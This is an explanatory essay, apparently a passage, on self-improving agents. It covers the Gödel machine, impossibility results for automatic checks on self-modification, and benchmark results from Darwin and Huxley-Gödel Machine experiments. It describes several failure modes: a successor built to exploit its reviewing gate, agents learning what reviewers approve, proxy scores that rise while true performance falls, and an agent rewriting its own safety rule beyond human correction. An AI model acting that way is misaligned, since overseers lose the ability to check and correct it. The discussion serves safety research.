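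A program can work on its own code in this way because of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to the procedure of simulation, evaluation and modification. The limit T ensures that the simulation finishes. Without it, a program that ran forever would keep the procedure from finishing, and Kleene's theorem would not apply.

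The theorem guarantees that such a program exists, but not that each version is better than the last. Zhang and colleagues say that whether performance rises also depends on the program's goal, how it evaluates itself and how it makes changes. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

A limited period can still be enough to justify approving a particular successor if later results count for less. Suppose daily utility is between 0 and 1, and the days have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The utility from all days after the tenth is then worth less than 0.001 in total. If the original agent could establish that a successor would be ahead by 0.01 in weighted utility after ten days, later days could not reverse that lead.

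A more patient agent has to look much further ahead. If each day counts for 99.9% as much as the day before, about 4,600 days must pass before all the later days together are worth less than 1% of the total. An agent that cares equally about every day can't dismiss the later days, however far ahead it looks. A successor might work perfectly for T days and fail on the next one, and approval that covers only those T days wouldn't prevent this.

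Simulation also takes longer as the successor grows. If A(m) uses 100 times as much computing per decision, A(n) needs as much time to reproduce one of A(m)'s decisions as it spends on 100 of its own. It may be able to do this for a few decisions before handing over, but not for every decision A(m) will make. For the rest, it has to rely on a bound for the family or on evidence from the decisions it has checked.

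### No member is an exact maximiser

The family might seem to change the question, because the original agent aimed to become a better expected-utility maximiser, while A(n) and every later member maximise only over the actions they can examine.

In some problems, a member of the family can maximise expected utility exactly. For example, an agent with enough time to measure all 3,628,800 orders of ten addresses will find the shortest route. Other problems have no best action. Suppose an agent may name any positive whole number k and receives a utility of 1 − 1/k. Whatever number it names, a larger one would be better. If A(n) names n, its loss, measured from the limit of 1, is 1/n, so the family approaches the limit although no agent could reach it.

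An unreachable ideal can still be a useful standard. The announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* illustrates this with chess, where knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is very far from enough to build Deep Blue, but someone who doesn't know even that is confused about the game. In the family, the ideal defines the loss, and the agent only needs to find a successor that is closer to the ideal.

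An agent with a small loss can still behave very differently from a perfect maximiser, because two agents can earn almost the same utility by completely different actions. A small average loss is also compatible with a rare disaster, since an agent that is perfect 99.9% of the time and loses everything otherwise has an average loss of only 0.001. If such a disaster matters more than its effect on the average suggests, the utility function omits something, and every later member will omit it too.

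### The same criterion with different choices

A second objection is that the family brings back the same-choice rule in a more abstract form. Every member applies the same decision rule to its own beliefs and budget. In that sense, A(n) still requires its successor to choose as A(n) would with the successor's beliefs and budget.

The same-choice rule keeps the successor's choices exactly as good as the original's, but two agents with the same criterion can achieve very different amounts of value because they apply it to different beliefs and sets of actions. The successor can find the option worth 10 when the original knew only about the options worth 2 and 5.

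The objection is right that mistakes in the criterion pass from each member to the next. If A(1) takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because of how it compares actions, A(1,000) may do so too and lose the same $1,000,000, however much computing it has. A family whose members all take both boxes does not approach the best achievable utility in that problem. So a shared criterion is a reason to trust later members only if someone has shown that the losses of agents with that criterion tend to 0.

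The family can also exclude better designs. Suppose one family has the bound L(m) ≤ 1/m and another has L(m) ≤ 1/2ᵐ. To guarantee a loss below 0.001, an agent in the first family needs a budget of 1,001, while an agent in the second needs only 10. If the original agent belongs to the first family and accepts only members of that family, it will never switch to the second.

Zhang and colleagues describe Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, which also improves the ability to improve. Moving to a larger budget in the same family is weak self-improvement, and its total gain can never exceed the original member's loss. Changing to a family whose losses fall faster would be closer to strong self-improvement.

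The original could allow such a change by accepting any agent with the same utility function and a guaranteed loss below its own. Belonging to the same family would then be only one way to show that a successor meets this condition. It is convenient because one proof can cover every budget, so the original need only confirm that the successor has the same code and a larger budget. For a new design, the original would need a new proof or other evidence that the bound holds. Even within the family, the original needs evidence that a particular successor is beyond the point where more capacity can do harm.

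## Checking that the larger agent is in fact better

Evidence that the larger agent is better could be a proof or its test results. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts only a proof.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer with a single life of T time steps. At time t, its utility is the total reward it expects over the rest of that life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + ... + r(T)]

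The computer starts with an ordinary, possibly poor, problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the starting software, the rewards and costs of its operations, and whatever the designers know about the environment. It searches for a program that would rewrite the software, together with a proof that running this program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software alone. The computer runs the program as soon as the searcher finds both. The rewrite can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

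A rewrite has to do better than the machine's old software would if it kept running and searching for other rewrites. Suppose the delivery agent delivers 7 parcels a day, has 100 days left, and is considering successor K, which delivers 8 a day but cannot rewrite itself. K would deliver 800 parcels in total. If 10 more days of searching would find the agent a successor that delivers 9 a day, continuing to search would yield 10 × 7 + 90 × 9 = 880 parcels, so the agent rejects K. If the search would take 60 more days, continuing would yield only 60 × 7 + 40 × 9 = 780, and K is better. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine's rewrites are globally optimal, given its resources and its initial way of searching.

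The 2013 announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* says that this criterion "is underspecified" but does not explain why. One possible reason is that the machine can prove K better than carrying on only if it can prove a limit on what its own later search will achieve, and the criterion does not specify how to prove that limit before the search is done. Which successors the machine accepts therefore depends heavily on its axioms, and two machines with the same goal and hardware could accept different ones. Fallenstein and Soares object more precisely that the machine cannot prove that any change is strictly better than staying as it is.

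Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, either at all or in the time available. He thinks this should not worry anyone, since people also cannot do much without a proof that a rewrite is useful. But engineers often adopt a new design because it did well in trials, and many of these designs are improvements.

### No automatic check is always right

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic check could accept every improvement and nothing else. They treat agents as programs and call the check a gate. Given the current program p and a candidate replacement q, the gate must always halt and output yes or no. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

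Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 if it outputs something else or runs forever. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and does the opposite of what the answer calls for:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate is not sound.
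- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate is not complete.

Kleene's theorem allows a program to refer to its own code in this way, and Zhang and colleagues also used it for their self-improving programs. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Their proof also constructs a candidate that exploits the gate. A less extreme version could arise in practice if an agent learned to predict what its reviewer would approve.

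Moser and colleagues show that no gate can meet even the weaker requirement of finding one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. This holds even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. The list can begin with a program that outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of p. Only the first program could be an improvement, and it is one only if the gate doesn't select it.

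A gate that flips coins but must be right at least two thirds of the time on every pair does no better, because an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer, which would give a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret may prevent a particular agent from building q, but q still exists. The theorems apply only to automatic procedures, so they do not cover a gate that consults a person.

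A gate can be trivially sound by rejecting every replacement, or trivially complete by accepting every one. The Gödel machine is a more useful sound gate, if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list every pair of programs the gate accepts by working through all possible proofs, but it could not list every true improvement. In some improvements, the old program scores 0 only because it runs forever, and no procedure can confirm all such cases.

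These results apply to gates that must handle any program. In the family of agents A(1), A(2), ..., A(n) only has to judge its own design with more computing power, and there is no reason for that design to contain code that runs the gate and then acts contrary to its verdict. Moser and colleagues suggest that giving the gate more computing power than the proposing agent might restore some guarantees, but in this family the checking agent always has less computing power than the candidate.

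### A rising score can hide a falling one

Time limits make the problem solvable. If the gate considers only a fixed number of proposals and runs each for at most T steps, it can try them all and select one that scores higher than p within the limit, if there is one. The program q no longer causes trouble, because a candidate that runs the gate inside itself will time out and score 0. The gate may spend T steps on each candidate, so running the whole gate takes longer than T steps.

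But a gate of this kind can accept a series of changes that each make the agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series in which every new version speeds up one task that the old version solved slowly, but no longer solves another. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved after the limit | Never solved | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
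| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate measures something slightly different from the real goal, and the difference grows with every change, even though none of these versions tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They do not say how quickly the scores could diverge if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

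The example assumes that slow answers are as good as fast ones. If the vans must leave at eight, a route delivered at nine is worthless, so the gate's time limit is part of the real goal. If the vans can wait, a short limit is especially misleading for this family of agents, because a larger agent may take longer over each decision. A limit that suited A(n) could count A(m)'s better but slower answers as failures.

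### Small mistakes in choosing a successor

Even if its test is not faulty, an agent may make small mistakes in choosing its successors. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* found that perfectly rational agents lose nothing by being able to rewrite themselves. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but allows agents to make errors.

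At each step, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow next, and gets a utility between 0 and 1. Each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, so the agent's total discounted utility from any point onwards is at most 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues call the agent an ε-optimiser if the value of its choice, judged at the time, is at most ε below that of the best possible choice. They then ask how much worse its later policy can be than its first one, with discounting starting at the later time.

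A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. If the agent is an ε-optimiser at the start, this discounted loss can't exceed ε. So on average:

Loss at step t ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹, and never more than 1/(1 − γ)

The first limit grows exponentially with t. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each step is a day, so the agent can earn at most 10 from any day onwards, and suppose ε is 0.01:

| Day | Largest possible average loss from that day onwards |
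|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, which is everything |

The agent could accept a successor that permanently stops delivering parcels on day 67, because the loss, as valued on day 1, is less than 0.01. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come within a factor of γ of the limit. They measure alignment with the original goal by this kind of loss, so in the worst case alignment decays exponentially.

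Tětek and colleagues also study agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount rates. The losses from these errors, by contrast, do not grow with time, because the agent never accepts a change that looks worse by its nearly correct knowledge. With γ at 0.9, an error of up to 0.01 in each day's utility can cause a loss of 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. An error of up to 0.01 in the probabilities of the next observation can cause a loss of up to about 1.65 by their bound. These losses are larger than 0.01, but an agent that could not rewrite itself might lose just as much.

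The exponential result from Tětek and colleagues describes the worst case, so an imperfect agent need not decay this way. The result also assumes that the agent can make any rewrite at any time and that nobody corrects it. By its own discounted standard, the agent never loses more than ε. The decay matters if the agent discounts the future only to make planning easier, while the people relying on it care about day 67 as much as day 1.

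The result applies to every member of the family with some remaining loss, since each is an imperfect optimiser. A larger budget may reduce ε, but when γ is 0.9, dividing ε by ten postpones the total loss by only about 22 days. A better remedy is to judge each successor by how it will perform from the day it takes over. If every successor is within ε of the best at that point, the loss never exceeds ε. The family's loss bound could guarantee this if it covered everything from the handover onwards.

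However, the agent would apply this rule with the same imperfect judgement. It could plan to drop the rule on day 67, because it estimates on day 1 that the resulting loss would be less than 0.01. The rule is reliable only if the agent cannot rewrite it.

### When a larger agent outruns its data

A larger agent may also be worse at learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that learns from examples to sort cases into two classes, such as roads that will be open and roads that will be closed. The agent can rewrite the set of prediction rules it chooses from.

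They measure the capacity of such a set by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. In one of their examples, the agent predicts with polynomials and can raise their degree. Polynomials of degree 19 can sort any 20 distinct points on a line in every possible way, so their capacity is 20. Suppose the agent's examples are 20 past days, each labelled "open" or "closed" by a coin toss. Some polynomial of degree 19 will match all 20 labels, but that match is no evidence that it will predict day 21 correctly.

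An agent that rewards a good fit to past data could keep raising the degree, since a higher degree never fits worse. The degree may grow without limit even if each step looks harmless. The main theorem therefore covers every prediction rule that the agent could ever reach by its own way of accepting changes. By this theorem, the agent has a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all these rules has finite capacity. A general guarantee means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever the true frequencies of the cases.

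The theorem applies well-known results about learning to this larger collection. If the collection's capacity is at most K, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to K. If its capacity is infinite, then however many examples the agent has, the collection's rules can sort some larger set of cases in every possible way, so there is some true pattern the agent will fail to learn. Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent separately is not enough, because a set with only one rule has a capacity of 0, but a series of such sets can together contain rules of every degree.

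Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a rewrite only if it passes two tests, which they call the Two-Gate rule:

- The new version makes fewer errors on separate data, by a margin that covers the likely measurement error plus a fixed amount τ.
- All its prediction rules belong to a collection whose capacity is capped in advance.

With high probability, every accepted rewrite then reduces the true error rate by at least τ, which limits the number of rewrites. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the collection has 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten rewrites.

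Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ran simulations that compared agents that follow this rule with agents that accept any rewrite that raises their utility. The abstract of the first version of *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* reports that the results supported the theory but gives no figures. The proofs are much stronger evidence here, since the simulations could cover only a few cases.

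Whether the theorem's guarantee holds as the budget n grows without limit depends on how the agent uses the budget. If larger members only search the same set of prediction rules more thoroughly, the set's capacity stays the same and the guarantee still holds. Wang, Dorchen and Jin also prove that moving to an equivalent computer changes how long learning takes, but changes the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. If larger members use increasingly complicated prediction rules, with no limit on their complexity, no single guarantee covers the whole family.

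A growing family can still have a guarantee at each stage if its capacity grows slowly enough compared with its data. With K for the capacity and N for the number of examples, the likely error from having limited data is roughly proportional to √(K/N). Leaving out constant factors:

| Capacity allowed | With 10,000 examples | With 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| K = √N | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| K = N/100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
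| K = N | 1 | 1 |

The error shrinks towards 0 only in the first row. A(n) would therefore have reason to refuse a successor with a more complicated model of the roads until it has recorded enough days of deliveries, even if it had enough computing power to run that successor.

An agent can lose this worst-case guarantee and still learn well. Wang, Dorchen and Jin note that large neural networks often learn far better than such bounds predict. They also assume the examples are independent draws from an unchanging source, which is false for a delivery agent whenever its choice of road affects what it observes.

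People might also lose the ability to correct such an agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that human feedback is a kind of training data, so an agent with unlimited capacity might match every correction it received without learning the general lesson. The Two-Gate rule would not prevent this if the agent could also rewrite the rule. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say that either something outside the agent must protect the rule or every change to the rule must pass the capacity test. They do not claim to have fully solved this problem.

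### Replacing proof with tests

In practice, systems that rewrite themselves mostly rely on tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into use. One of the best-known prototypes, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code but replaces the proof with scores on programming tasks.

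Each agent in this system is a program built around a large language model, which writes the code. The system starts with one agent, which produces a modified version of its own code. The system tests the new agent, adds it to an archive and chooses another agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores. A poor modification does not end the search, because the system can return to other agents in the archive.

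*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in this way of choosing, which is that an agent's own score was only weakly related to how well its descendants later did. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the similar Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores predicted the descendants' success perfectly.

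Their own system instead judges an agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. If an agent passes 4 of 10 tests but its descendants pass 45 of 60, it gets 49/70, or 70%. An agent that passes 6 of 10 but whose descendants pass only 24 of 60 gets 30/70, or 43%. The system would usually modify the first agent again, even though it passed fewer tests itself. With this measure, the correlation rose to 0.78.

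Wang, Piękos and colleagues ran all the systems with the same starting agent and the same language models, and allowed each 800 individual tests. Polyglot is a second set of programming problems:

| System | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

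All three systems found agents that scored better than the original, although SICA ran into repeated errors on the first set after 360 tests. The differences between the systems are less certain, because the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% on 60 tasks is two tasks, which could easily be luck. Each system also picked its best agent using the same tasks used for the final score, so the optimiser's curse may have inflated these results.

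A fairer check uses tasks that played no part in the search. In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tried it on 207 tasks from a related set that it had not seen. It solved 40.1% of them, 11 tasks more than the starting agent, which solved 34.8%. A leading agent designed by people solved 39.6% with the same language model. So some of the improvement carried over to new problems, but the claim that the system matches human designers rests on a difference of one task.

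The Huxley-Gödel Machine can choose its final agent by a cautious estimate of each agent's success rate, which reduces the effect of lucky scores. Suppose one agent has passed 3 tests out of 3 and another has passed 50 out of 60. The first has the better record, but it could easily be a mediocre agent that was lucky. If all success rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 5% chance that the first agent's true rate is below 47%. For the second agent, there is a 5% chance that it is below about 74%, so the cautious estimate favours the second.

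### Are these systems expected-utility maximisers?

The search in the Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to maximise the expected value of an explicit utility function, the final agent's average success over all the tasks. Its method for choosing which agents to test and modify only approximates this goal.

Each agent inside the search prompts a language model to write code and runs the result. It has no explicit utility function and does not calculate the expected utility of handing over to its modified version, so it is not a maximiser in any clear sense. The search selects which agents to keep, and the agents do not rewrite the search. These experiments therefore show that tests can find better programs, but not that an expected-utility maximiser would approve its own replacement.

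Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that their system could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good, on average, the best descendant of each agent would be. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, that proofs use none of the budget and that every modification uses one unit of it. In Schmidhuber's original design, by contrast, the machine runs only once, searching takes time, and a bad rewrite can do lasting harm.

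The changes are also narrower than those a self-modifying maximiser might want. The Huxley-Gödel Machine edits instructions and code but leaves the language model unchanged. When Wang, Piękos and colleagues gave the final agent a stronger language model, it solved 48.8% of the 207 unseen tasks instead of 40.1%. That replacement is closer to moving from A(n) to A(m), but the researchers, not the agent, made it.

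### Risks over many changes

The 2013 argument against relying on tests was that the risk of catastrophe builds up over many changes. For example, an independent 1% risk at each change gives a total risk of about 63% over 100 changes.

Ruling out small risks by testing takes very many tests. If 60 independent tests produce no disaster, the risk could still be as high as 4.9% at the usual 95% confidence level. To keep the total risk over 100 changes below 1%, the risk of each change must be at most about 0.01%. To establish this by testing alone, the agent would need to test each change about 30,000 times without a disaster, under conditions that match real use.

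The figure of 63% also depends on independence. The total can be very different even if each change still has a 1% risk when considered alone:

| How the risks are related | Chance of at least one disaster in 100 changes |
|---|---|
| All changes are independent | 63% |
| Half of all designs have a 2% risk at every change, and the others have none | 43% |
| One shared fault makes either every change fail or none | 1% |
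| Exactly one of the 100 changes will fail | 100% |

Proof may be safer over a long series of replacements because the proofs can share a single source of error. If there is a 1% chance that the agent's axioms about its hardware are false, and there is no other source of error, the total risk is at most 1% however many proofs rely on those axioms. Tests can share faults too. If every test leaves out icy roads, 100 agents in a row that fail on ice may all pass.

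The risk of each change may also grow if an agent weakens its own tests. Suppose the first change has a 0.1% risk of disaster and each further change adds another 0.1 percentage points, so that the hundredth has a 10% risk. The first ten changes together carry a risk of only about 5%, but the chance of at least one disaster over all hundred is more than 99%.

The calculation counts only disasters that nobody can undo. Wang, Piękos and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a faulty program from affecting anything outside it, and their archive kept earlier versions. If the delivery agent stores its old code and can restore it after a bad day, it loses one day's parcels when an upgrade fails. In that case, the risk that builds up comes from changes that could damage the stored copy, prevent the agent from restoring it or do lasting harm before anyone notices.
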